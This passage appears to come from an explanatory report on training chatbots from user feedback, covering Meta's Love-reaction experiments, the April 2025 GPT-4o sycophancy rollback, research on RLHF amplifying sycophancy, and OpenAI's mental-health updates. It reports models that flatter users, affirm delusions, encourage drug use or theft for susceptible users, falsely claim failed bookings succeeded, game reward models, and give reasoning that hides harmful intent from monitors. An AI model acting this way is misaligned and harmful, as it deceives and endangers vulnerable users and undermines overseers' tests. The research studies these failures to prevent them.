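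Meta trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. All three versions used a weight of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, but the weight for hearts from users was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Meta then randomly assigned users to the versions and collected at least a million prompts for each version.

| | Weight of 0 | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in Love reactions in real use | – | +9.7% | +28% |
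| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Over-refusal on test prompts | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |

At a starting rate of 0.1%, a 28% increase means about 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. The smaller increase is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7% to 19%. Both versions became more cheerful, and the gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye for no reason, an example of a model learning to score well on its reward model instead of helping the user.

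Han and colleagues write in their summary that the method raises Love reactions "while maintaining helpfulness and safety". Their figures don't support that for the 28% gain, which came with a 16% fall in the helpfulness score and more safety violations. Violations rose no more at the higher weight on Love reactions than at the lower one, so the effect on safety isn't simply proportional to that weight. The experiment measured approval in production traffic but safety only on test prompts, so it can't show whether users received more harmful responses.

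Meta's reward model sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because users seldom react warmly to them. Filtering the training data for this problem helped only slightly, so the researchers relied on the separate safety reward to counteract it. The reward model was also poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones.

### Learning from what users type next

A correction contains more information than a heart reaction because it can explain what was wrong. It can also be used to create the missing pair of responses. In one of two methods that Jin and colleagues at Meta tested, a model uses the user's next message to rewrite its unsatisfactory response, and the rewrite is paired with the original and marked as better. For requests with no follow-up, their other method generates 64 responses, and a reward model chooses the best and worst for that user based on a summary of the user's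 past conversations.

The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on both kinds of pairs and had OpenAI's o3 compare its responses with ChatGPT's original ones in WildChat. Llama won 32.5% of the comparisons before this training, 52.0% after training on the rewrites, and 51.3% after training with the other method. Ten people also compared the trained models with the original Llama. They preferred the model trained on the rewrites 72.6% of the time and the model trained with the other method 74.0% of the time.

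Much of the gain from rewriting did not depend on what users had said. When the model wrote new responses without seeing the feedback and trained on those, it won 46.3%. User feedback accounted for about 6 of the nearly 20 percentage points gained. The researchers also had to filter the rewrites with a reward model, because the conversations contained poor prompts, harmful feedback and contradictory requests. Without filtering, the improvement was 2.5 points instead of 23.4.

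A second experiment tested reasoning. Simulated users pointed out where the mistake was in a mathematics solution but did not correct it. Average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. This gain came from accurate feedback, whereas real users may often point to the wrong step or to none.

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to learn from follow-up messages without a rewrite or a reward model. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no answer, the model writes "YES, water is wet", and the user complains about the extra words. The method calculates how likely the model was to write each token of its answer, then recalculates the probabilities with the complaint included in the prompt. Training makes tokens more likely if the complaint raised their probability and less likely if it lowered it. If the complaint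 lowered the probability of the comma after "YES" from 60% to 10%, the training signal for that comma would be log(0.10/0.60), or about −1.8.

Researchers trained four small models on 14,000 WildChat conversations. Qwen3-8B improved from 83.9% to 85.0% on a test of following instructions and from 62.5% to 63.3% on a test of knowledge. The smaller Qwen3-4B improved much more on a general test of response quality, from 37.9% to 46.1%, but fell from 9.0% to 7.8% on hard mathematics and coding prompts. None of these benchmarks measures harmful output. If a user complained about a justified refusal, this training could make the model less likely to refuse next time.

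### How noisy the feedback is

Another 2025 study, *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi), found that feedback can make a model worse. The researchers examined WildChat and LMSYS, the latter a collection of conversations from a site where people compare chatbots. They labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations, and found that more than half of the messages in the later stages of a conversation contained feedback. Recognising feedback automatically was difficult. With their best prompt, GPT-4o-mini found 36% of the feedback in these conversations, and 61% of the messages it flagged were feedback.

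Praise was an especially poor guide to safety. Prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and when the researchers read them, they found users praising the model for not refusing improper requests. Some people trying to jailbreak a model also praised it to encourage it to continue.

The researchers then tested whether complaints were more useful. They had GPT-4o-mini replace responses that had drawn a complaint with better ones, using either the original request alone or both the request and the complaint. They trained two small models, Vicuna and Mistral, on 20,000 conversations of each kind. GPT-4 graded the results on MT-Bench, which has 80 short two-part questions, and on 500 longer and more complex requests from WildBench.

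| Model and source of conversations | MT-Bench, without complaint | MT-Bench, with complaint | WildBench, without complaint | WildBench, with complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral, LMSYS | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints improved results in three of four cases on the short questions but worsened them in all four on the harder WildBench questions. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state clearly what the user wants, and that a model trained to guess at unstated wishes may follow clear instructions less closely.

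Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend dispute the conclusion that feedback is inherently noisy in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026). They agree that much of it shouldn't be used for general training. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the correction is right for that person but wrong for most others. A model classified only 47.9% of the feedback in their sample as applicable to everyone who asks the same question.

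The researchers then tested whether feedback helps a model fix a response. In one experiment, they planted errors in good answers, for example by swapping cause and effect, so they knew what needed correcting. In another, they used complaints from real conversations, keeping only those the model had classified as applying to everyone. A larger and a smaller model revised each answer with and without the feedback.

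| Share of problems fixed | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, larger model | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted errors, smaller model | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real complaints, larger model | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaints, smaller model | 26% | 53% |

Yet another model, used to judge the revisions, often preferred the wrong one. In the cases with real complaints where only the revision made with feedback fixed the problem, the judge chose it 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller. The researchers argue that earlier studies underestimated how much feedback helps because they relied on such judges.

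The evidence from planted errors is stronger because the automatic check of whether a problem had been fixed agreed closely with human annotators (0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). For real complaints, agreement was only 0.24, so some of the judge's choices that were counted as mistakes may have been correct. With planted errors, the judge chose the right revision 54.6% of the time for the larger model and 80.9% for the smaller. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also tested single revisions and did not train a model on them. Their result is a reason to doubt the GPT-4 grades in the study by Liu and colleagues, but it doesn't show that training on the complaints would have improved the models.

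### Four ways to use feedback

A developer that learns of a problem can retrain the model, build a test, change its written policy, or adjust the safeguards around the model. These changes differ in speed and in what they can fix.

Retraining changes the model's own behaviour, so the improvement can carry over to requests that no user has complained about. It can also change behaviour that nobody wanted to change, as it did when Meta's model became less helpful. Retraining is also slower than editing a rule. Each round of reinforcement learning in Meta's experiment took 256 specialised chips one to two days, not counting the time to collect feedback and test the result.

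Developers can also use feedback to test a model without adding it to the training data. Meta used its reward model, which predicts Love reactions, to score ten earlier versions of its chatbot on 10,000 fixed prompts. The scores correlated at 0.95 with the actual changes in Love reactions when users tried those versions. Meta could therefore use the scores to block an update that users would like less, though Han and colleagues recommend using them only alongside checks of safety and factual accuracy.

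User reports can show that a policy is too strict or too loose, or that it does not cover a new problem. In a May 2024 safety update, OpenAI (2024) said that using GPT-4 to help develop its content policies and make moderation decisions let it refine the policies faster. After a policy change, a developer has to regrade old responses before comparing them with new ones.

The quickest changes are often to the safeguards around the model, such as filters, monitors and the instructions it receives in a product. OpenAI keeps monitoring categories of harmful content after a launch and adjusts its safeguards in response. For GPT-6 Astra, it extended its monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all external use in which the model operates tools.

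OpenAI's tests of agents in simulated workplaces show that instructions alone can substantially reduce unintended outcomes, such as unauthorised purchases or data leaks. GPT-5.6 Sol caused such an outcome in 18.8% of these deliberately difficult tests. When OpenAI added a policy stating when the agent must ask the user for approval, the rate fell to 8.0% without any change to the model's weights. Astra's rate was already low, and the same policy reduced it only from 3.4% to 3.0%. A safeguard outside the model can make up for much of the model's poor judgement, but it protects people only in products the developer controls.

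### From a flagged error to a test of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI tests new models on conversations in which users flagged an earlier model's answer as factually wrong. For example, ChatGPT might say that a bridge opened in 1932, and a user who knows it opened in 1923 might flag the answer. OpenAI removes identifying information from such conversations and collects them into a test set. It then gives the conversations to a new model and checks whether each new answer contains any factual error and whether it repeats the one the user flagged.

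The two measures can give different results. If the new model gives the right year for the bridge but names the wrong engineer, it has avoided the flagged error but still made a mistake. A developer that tracked only repeated errors could report steady progress while the model replaced old errors with new ones. If it tracked only whether an answer contained any error, it couldn't tell whether the model still made the one the user reported.

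OpenAI reports that Astra made substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was significantly less likely to repeat the flagged ones, especially at settings where it reasons very little before answering.

This test, like OpenAI's others built from earlier models' failures, gives much higher error rates than ordinary use and tends to favour the newer model. A fairer comparison would also test both models on conversations that users flagged after Astra's release.

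A better score also doesn't show that the flags caused the improvement. OpenAI changed much else between the two models, from the pre-training data to the grading used in reinforcement learning. To isolate the effect of the flags, it would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with the flagged conversations and one without, and test both on flagged conversations left out of both training sets.

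Even a perfect score would cover only the kinds of mistakes people notice. The user in the example flagged the date because they already knew the right one. A user who believed the date would have had no reason to flag it and might have thanked the chatbot for the answer.

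## When rewarding user approval makes a model more harmful

If a user thanks a chatbot for a wrong answer, a developer that trains on users' reactions will reward the mistake. This training can produce sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear even when it is false or against their interests. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT so sycophantic that the company withdrew the update within days.

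### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was then the model behind ChatGPT. Since launching it there in May 2024, OpenAI had released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness. For each update, staff tested many small training changes separately, then combined them in one model.

During reinforcement learning, OpenAI uses several rewards to score responses for qualities such as correctness, safety, and adherence to the Model Spec, the company's description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the April update added another reward, based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

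The combined model then went through OpenAI's usual checks. Offline tests, which need no users, generally looked good, including those of the model's behaviour. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, comparing the reactions of a small number of users who got the new version with those of other users. Those who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the experts who talk to each new model before release said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.

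OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users rather than ordinary users whom the model might flatter.

OpenAI released the update despite the testers' unease because users had reacted well to it in an A/B test. But the test could not show whether the testers were right, because OpenAI judged such tests partly by thumbs ratings, which it had just added to the training. A model trained to earn thumbs up should do well on a test that counts them, whether or not its answers are good for users.

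The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see from early use, including user feedback, that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the model's standing instructions, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Some responses were worse than flattery. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes a user who told GPT-4o that they felt like both "god" and a "prophet". The model replied, "That's incredibly powerful." Another user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger. ChatGPT offered "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew", according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT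 each week, but OpenAI did not report how many received such answers or came to harm.

OpenAI is much surer of what it did than of why the model changed. It states that it added the new reward, had no release test for sycophancy, and overrode its testers' doubts. It writes that each change "may have played a part" in making the model sycophantic. It believes that the changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings "likely" amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. Earlier that week, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had given a simpler explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI reported no comparison with the same update trained without the ratings, so how much the ratings contributed is unknown.

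### How a second reward can change which answer wins

Suppose a user shows a chatbot a bad business plan. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on approval. A flattering answer scores 0.6 on the main reward and 0.9 on approval. If the developer adds approval to the main reward with a weight of *w*, the totals are 0.8 + 0.5*w* for the honest answer and 0.6 + 0.9*w* for the flattering one. The totals are equal when *w* is 0.5. Above that, the flattering answer has the higher total, even though the honest answer still scores higher on the main reward.

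The last two columns of the table show how often a model that flattered 10% of the time before training would flatter after ideal training. Both include the RLHF penalty for moving away from the original model, at a strength of 0.1 in the first and 0.02 in the second.

| Weight on approval | Honest total | Flattering total | Flattery, stronger penalty | Flattery, weaker penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
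| 0.25 | 0.925 | 0.825 | 4% | Under 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.75 | 1.175 | 1.275 | 23% | 94% |

With a weight of 0.75, the flattering answer scores only 0.1 higher, but strong enough training makes the model give it almost every time, whereas the same training with a weight of 0.25 almost eliminates it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a general version of this result in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Training against a reward makes a model more likely to agree with a user's false belief if agreeing answers are overrepresented among high-scoring answers, and less likely if they are underrepresented. The effect is small when the model almost always gives the same kind of answer before training, because training then has few alternatives to select from.

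Shapira and colleagues also measured how often real reward models score agreement with a user's mistake above a correction. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief, for example by having the user suggest a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. The researchers also had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers increased, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the rest. Although these reward models usually scored corrections higher, training a model to maximise their scores would still make it more sycophantic on a large minority of questions.

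Most sycophancy may begin before preference training, however. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models whose developers had published a version from each stage of training. Three tests measured whether a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, repeats the user's opinions, and excessively validates people who ask for advice. Across the nine combinations of model and test, models that had learned to imitate example responses but had not yet been trained on preferences already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine combinations, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

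These results make it harder to blame users, or people's preferences generally, for sycophancy in every chatbot, since developers choose the example responses. But the three models learned from datasets of preferred and rejected answers, and none of the comparisons tested what OpenAI did in April 2025, when it gave a model already in use an extra reward for pleasing its users.

### What models learn when ratings are the only reward

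Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested a more extreme case, in which thumbs ratings were the only reward. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, and used other models to simulate users and rate its replies. They trained it on those ratings and repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped improving.

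| Setting | What users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Talking about personal problems | Support for something harmful they wanted to do | To encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Booking a trip with a tool that fails | Not hearing about the error | To claim the booking had worked, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on trying something risky | A good experience after trying it | To leave out the dangers |
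| Politics | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

At the start, the model's behaviour was almost entirely acceptable, apart from some of its advice on risky actions. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. The researchers saw the same pattern in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion weights.

In those experiments every user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for conversations about personal problems. The researchers therefore made only 2% of the users in that setting reward it. The model learned to recognise these users from clues in their background and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This happened even when the susceptible users weren't described as gullible.

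An invented example shows why training would produce this strategy. Suppose 90% of ordinary users approve of honest advice and 10% approve of encouragement. Among susceptible users, 20% approve of honest advice and all approve of encouragement. If 2% of users are susceptible, a model that is honest with everyone gets 88.6% approval, and one that encourages everyone gets 11.8%. A model that encourages only the susceptible users gets 90.2%. The developer would see approval rise by 1.6 points and might well take it for an ordinary improvement.

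Public tests of sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect the change. Even when all users rewarded bad behaviour, the trained models often scored about the same as before training, and when only 2% did, the scores showed no difference. General tests contain few of the cues that trigger the behaviour, so testers are most likely to find it in conversations like those used in training, which usually only the developer has.

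Williams and colleagues tried two kinds of remedy. One was to mix ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up as much as 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. They did improve the model's scores on the public tests, so a developer that relied on those scores would have underestimated the problem.

The other remedy was to have a second model, GPT-4o mini, read each conversation and remove the harmful ones before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions tested was clearly the best. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned instead to discourage users from travelling, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter was less likely to flag this, and users were probably less likely to object to it. Elsewhere, the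 borderline conversations that the filter let through were enough to teach the model to behave badly.

When the researchers let the trained model reason before replying, its reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. A monitor that relies on such reasoning could miss the problem, as one of Anthropic's monitors mostly did with Mythos 5.

The experiments show that if some users reward harmful answers, a model trained with ordinary methods can learn to produce those answers and which users to give them to. They can't show how many real users would reward such answers, because the users were simulated and responded according to the researchers' instructions. The researchers concede that the setting about risky actions was unrealistic. The conversations were also only one or two exchanges long, and no other reward encouraged honesty, as one did in GPT-4o's training.

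The researchers did not run the experiment on real people because it would have been very costly and could have raised ethical problems. They point to another study in which RLHF led models to mislead human annotators who were checking their answers to factual and coding questions. That study makes the basic mechanism more credible, but not the targeting of particular users, since a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge it.

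### Whether people prefer sycophantic answers

The strongest evidence that people reward sycophancy comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first compared advice from 11 models with advice written by people. The models endorsed the user's actions 49% more often. One set of questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. When the forum had decided that the person was in the wrong, the models took that person's side 51% of the time.

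In one of three experiments on the effects of such advice, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot instructed either to support or to disapprove of what they had done. People who got support rated themselves 25% higher on how right they had been, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the chatbot's answers 9% higher in quality and were 13% more willing to use it again. Many described the supportive chatbot as objective or fair.

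The comparison exaggerates the effect of an ordinary sycophantic chatbot, because the other chatbot was critical rather than neutral. In a preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) quote its instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some of the difference may have come from the critical chatbot making people doubt themselves. People may also have preferred the sycophantic one because it did not condemn them. The researchers tried neutral responses but found that people often took them as approval.

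Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, also looked at decisions people made without a chatbot. About 1,500 Americans each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much of a $3 payment to share with a stranger. Before each decision, they said which way they were leaning. Each person made about a third of the decisions after talking to a chatbot designed to resemble ordinary consumer products, about a third after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic, and the rest without a chatbot. The order was random.

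The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the way the person was leaning. Yet people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together after talking to it than they did with no chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% had predicted the opposite. The likely explanation is that the chatbot also supplied useful information, since it made people more accurate on questions with a right answer.

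Extra sycophancy removed most of this benefit. With the more sycophantic chatbot, 77% of the considerations supported the user, and people's decisions were about as far apart as with no chatbot. So sycophancy distorted their judgement, even though a moderately sycophantic chatbot was better than none. But these were mostly economic choices made in an experiment, and people may be less open to counterarguments when a chatbot tells them they were right in a quarrel with their sister. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which people became more extreme and more certain in their attitudes after talking to agreeable chatbots, and rated themselves as more intelligent and empathetic.

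People rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it again. This is compatible with the finding by Cheng and colleagues, who compared support with condemnation, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann compared ordinary support with even more of it. Together, the results suggest that people like a chatbot to be on their side but don't want much more flattery than they already get. That would fit the complaints about the GPT-4o update, though not the A/B test in which users had seemed to like it.

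### How current models score

Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models, including ones in leading chatbots as of September 2026. They sent each message in two versions, with the user leaning opposite ways, so a model that ignored the user's leaning would have given about as much opposition as support overall. Every model gave more support than opposition. This imbalance has shown no significant trend since 2024, so whatever developers have done about sycophancy since the GPT-4o episode hasn't visibly reduced it on this measure.

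Other tests measure different behaviour and can give very different results. The finished versions of the three open models that Yang and colleagues studied agreed with the user's stated opinion 92% to 94% of the time and abandoned correct answers under pressure 43% to 68% of the time. These models have only 3 to 8 billion weights, so the leading chatbots may do better.

One test presents a model with the same moral conflict twice, once from each person's side. A model that agrees with both people has no consistent view of who was right. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which 11 models affirmed whichever side the user took in 48% of cases. This test doesn't penalise a model for agreeing with a user who is right, as a simple count of agreements would.

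### Using ratings without teaching a model to chase them

User feedback is still useful. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and feedback from users helped it spot the April problem over a single weekend. Developers can use ratings to find possible failures, then have someone review those conversations and work out whether the model or the user was mistaken. Using ratings as a reward skips that review, so training reinforces whatever behaviour earned a high rating.

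*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from experience developing a chatbot. The team's predictions of which answers would get a thumbs up agreed well with its main reward model when comparing whole models, but they were unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning. When the chatbot asked a clarifying question, users often skipped the rating and rated the final answer instead, so training on ratings would discourage such questions. Like Meta's Love reactions, the ratings also clustered around goodbyes, where flattery is common. The team now uses the predictions only as additional scores when ranking several candidate answers. This is safer, but Shapira and colleagues found that choosing the highest-scoring of many answers can also amplify sycophancy.

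**Delayed ratings** would let people judge advice after seeing its results. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this with a simulated shopping assistant. A simulated customer might want a television with 8K resolution, but only the assistant could see the specifications of the three products on offer. When the customer rated the conversation immediately, training raised satisfaction but made the purchases worse, until the average customer would have done better to buy nothing. The assistant had learned to claim falsely that televisions had 8K resolution. When the customer gave the rating after seeing a simulated outcome, such as whether the television met the requirement, training improved both satisfaction and the purchases. The assistant trained with delayed ratings also performed better in a study with real participants.

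A shopper can soon check what a chatbot said about a television's resolution, but someone who leaves a job or stops speaking to a parent on its advice may not know for years whether the advice was good, and will never see what would have happened otherwise. After the April episode, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. That should help when people come to regret bad advice, but it may not when they go on liking the flattery, since people in experiments by Cheng and colleagues were more willing to return to the chatbot that had made them less willing to apologise.

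Expert review would have someone other than the user judge the answer. Shapira and colleagues suspect, but haven't tested, that sycophancy is worst when the same person writes the question and rates the answer, because someone with a false belief will tend to prefer answers that agree with it. If they are right, thumbs ratings are an especially risky reward, because they always come from the person who asked the question.

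Reviewers can't read every rated conversation, but they could check a sample of those with high ratings, particularly on health, money and relationships. They need to know the subject well enough to recognise a wrong answer. They also need enough of the record to tell when the model has lied, since in the booking experiment, for example, the conversation alone would not reveal that the booking had failed. Flattery aimed at the user can also sway reviewers. Earlier research cited in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* found that people sometimes prefer a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

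**A limit on the weight of approval** works in the business plan example, where any weight below 0.5 keeps the honest answer ahead. But the safe limit varies by question, because it equals the honest answer's lead on the main reward divided by the flattering answer's lead on approval. If the main reward scored the flattering answer at 0.75 instead of 0.6, the limit would fall from 0.5 to 0.125. If it scored the two answers equally, any positive weight would put the flattering answer ahead. A limit therefore protects users least on subjects where the main reward is worst at separating honest answers from flattering ones, which probably include personal advice. Meta's experiment with Love reactions is another reason for caution, because even its lower weight came with somewhat more safety violations.

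A developer could instead subtract points when the model agrees with a false belief. With a weight of 0.75 in the example, a penalty of just over 0.1 would give the honest answer the top score again. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy, though they have not tested it in training. The penalty should apply only when the user is wrong, or the model would learn to contradict people who are right. The developer must therefore reliably detect both agreement and error, and a model in training may find answers that evade detection.

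**Tests that can block a release** address the failure that OpenAI documented most clearly. After the April episode, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behaviour problems, including deception and unreliability, as reasons to stop a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on imperfect measurements or testers' impressions, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned an extra trial phase for volunteers and promised to announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations. Under these rules, the testers' unease could have stopped the April update. OpenAI did not say how strong such unease, or how bad a test score, would have to be to block a release.

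Cheng and colleagues want regulators to consider requiring such tests, because they doubt that companies will give up a behaviour that users like. The tests need to measure more than average sycophancy, because a model that had learned to exploit 2% of its users could pass a test built around the other 98%. Testers should also include users who seem lonely, dependent on the chatbot or easily persuaded, and report the results for these users separately.

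## Measured changes in harmful responses after updates

The best-documented case of a developer changing a released model to reduce harm is OpenAI's work on how ChatGPT responds to people in a mental health crisis. On 3 October 2025, about five months after withdrawing a sycophantic version of GPT-4o, the company updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to signs of psychosis, suicidal thoughts and emotional dependence. OpenAI has published several measurements of that update and later ones. Outside researchers who tested related models found more mixed results.

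### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how the company first wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, to good and bad replies in such conversations. A good reply doesn't affirm a delusion, picks up indirect hints of suicidal thoughts, and supports the user's relationships with other people. In one example, a frightened user writes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The model acknowledges the fear but says that no aircraft can do this, then suggests ways to calm down and people to contact.

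More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners helped by writing ideal replies, analysing or rating the replies of different models, or advising on the general approach.

OpenAI also built tests for emotional reliance and for delusions, psychosis and mania, which it did not have when it released the previous version in August. Its hard test conversations are typically very long and already contain bad replies from earlier models, so the model being tested has to change course.

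OpenAI then retrained the model and changed ChatGPT to move sensitive conversations that had started with other models to safer ones, offer crisis hotlines more widely, and remind people to take breaks during long sessions. Any improvement in real use could come from these product changes as well as from the retraining.

### Three sets of results

| | Psychosis, mania and delusions | Self-harm and suicide | Emotional reliance |
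|---|---|---|---|
| Non-compliant replies in real use, compared with August's GPT-5 (estimate) | 65% fewer | 65% fewer | 80% fewer |
| Undesired replies in clinicians' reviews, compared with GPT-4o | 39% fewer | 52% fewer | 42% fewer |
| Compliant replies in hard tests, August's GPT-5 | 27% | 77% | 50% |
| Compliant replies in hard tests, October's GPT-5 | 92% | 91% | 97% |

The estimates for real use are the closest to what users experienced. They include any reply that does not fully comply with OpenAI's taxonomies, so a reply that omits one recommended step may count the same as one that encourages a delusion. OpenAI did not publish the rates behind the percentages, and it warns that small differences in how it measures such rare conversations can change the results substantially.

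Psychiatrists and psychologists judged more than 1,800 replies to difficult conversations, and agreed with one another on whether a reply was acceptable 71% to 77% of the time. If each clinician misjudged 15% of replies at random, two of them would agree about 75% of the time. A true fall in bad replies from 40% to 20%, a reduction of half, would then appear as a fall from 43% to 29%, a reduction of about a third. Under this assumption, the clinicians' figures understate the improvement.

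But the disagreement may not be random. One psychiatrist may want the model to give a hotline number immediately, while another may want it to keep the person talking, and neither is simply mistaken. OpenAI calls the reviewers independent, but they came from the group of experts who had helped shape the model's replies, so they may have favoured the style the company was training it to use.

Failures fell most on the hard tests. In the psychosis test, they fell from 73% of replies to 8%, a relative reduction of 89%. As with its other Production Benchmarks, OpenAI had chosen conversations that its existing models handled badly, which helps to explain why the August model failed so often. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports smaller gains on two older self-harm tests, where failures fell from 12.6% to 6.7% and from 19.5% to 11.0%. On a test of 4,000 factual questions, the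 updated model gave false answers to 52%, up from 49%.

### Why the figures cannot be averaged

A relative reduction is the share of the old failures that disappeared, and an absolute reduction is the difference between the old and new rates. A fall from 2% to 1% is a relative reduction of 50% and an absolute reduction of one percentage point. In the psychosis test, the absolute reduction was 65 percentage points, which matches the 65% relative reduction in real use only by coincidence.

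OpenAI's three measures use different conversations, judges and definitions of failure, and the clinicians compared the update with a different model. An average of 65%, 39% and 89% would therefore not describe a change that any group of users experienced.

The figures leave open the possibility that GPT-5 was worse than GPT-4o when it was released, and that the update corrected this. If the results for psychosis all applied to the same conversations, the new model would make 61% as many mistakes as GPT-4o and 35% as many as August's GPT-5, so August's GPT-5 would have made about 1.7 times as many mistakes as GPT-4o (0.61 divided by 0.35). The figures can't establish this, because they come from different conversations.

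### How many people are affected

OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* applied this to the roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, which gives 560,000 people. An estimated 0.15%, or 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The same share showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some people belong to more than one of these groups, so the numbers can't be added.

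Small detection errors can greatly distort these estimates because the signs are so rare. If OpenAI's detector wrongly flagged 3 in 10,000 users, false alarms would make up more than 40% of the 0.07%. The detector also misses some people, and it flags possible signs of psychosis, which are not diagnoses.

OpenAI did not report how many of the 560,000 people received a bad reply, so the table uses invented starting rates and assumes that the number of people affected fell by 65%.

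| Share who received a bad reply before the update | People per week before | People per week after |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5,600 | 1,960 |
| 10% | 56,000 | 19,600 |
| 30% | 168,000 | 58,800 |

The number of people who see a bad reply may fall by a smaller proportion than the number of bad replies. Suppose 10% of replies to people in crisis are bad, an update reduces this to 3.5%, and each reply is independent. For someone who receives 20 replies, the chance of seeing at least one bad reply would fall from 88% to 51%. The proportional reduction would be smaller for people who receive more replies.

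Growth in use also offsets some of the improvement. *AI in Psychotherapy* applies the 0.07% to a later count of 900 million weekly users and gets 630,000 people. It also reports that 2.4 million messages a week show signs of psychosis or mania, but 0.01% of the 2.4 billion messages it cites is 240,000.

### Later updates, from GPT-5.1 to GPT-6

Some of the gains on the hard tests disappeared within six weeks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that GPT-5.1 Instant failed 11.7% of the mental health test, compared with 5.6% for the October model. Failures on emotional reliance rose from 1.4% to 5.5%. GPT-5.1 Instant still did much better than the August model on both tests.

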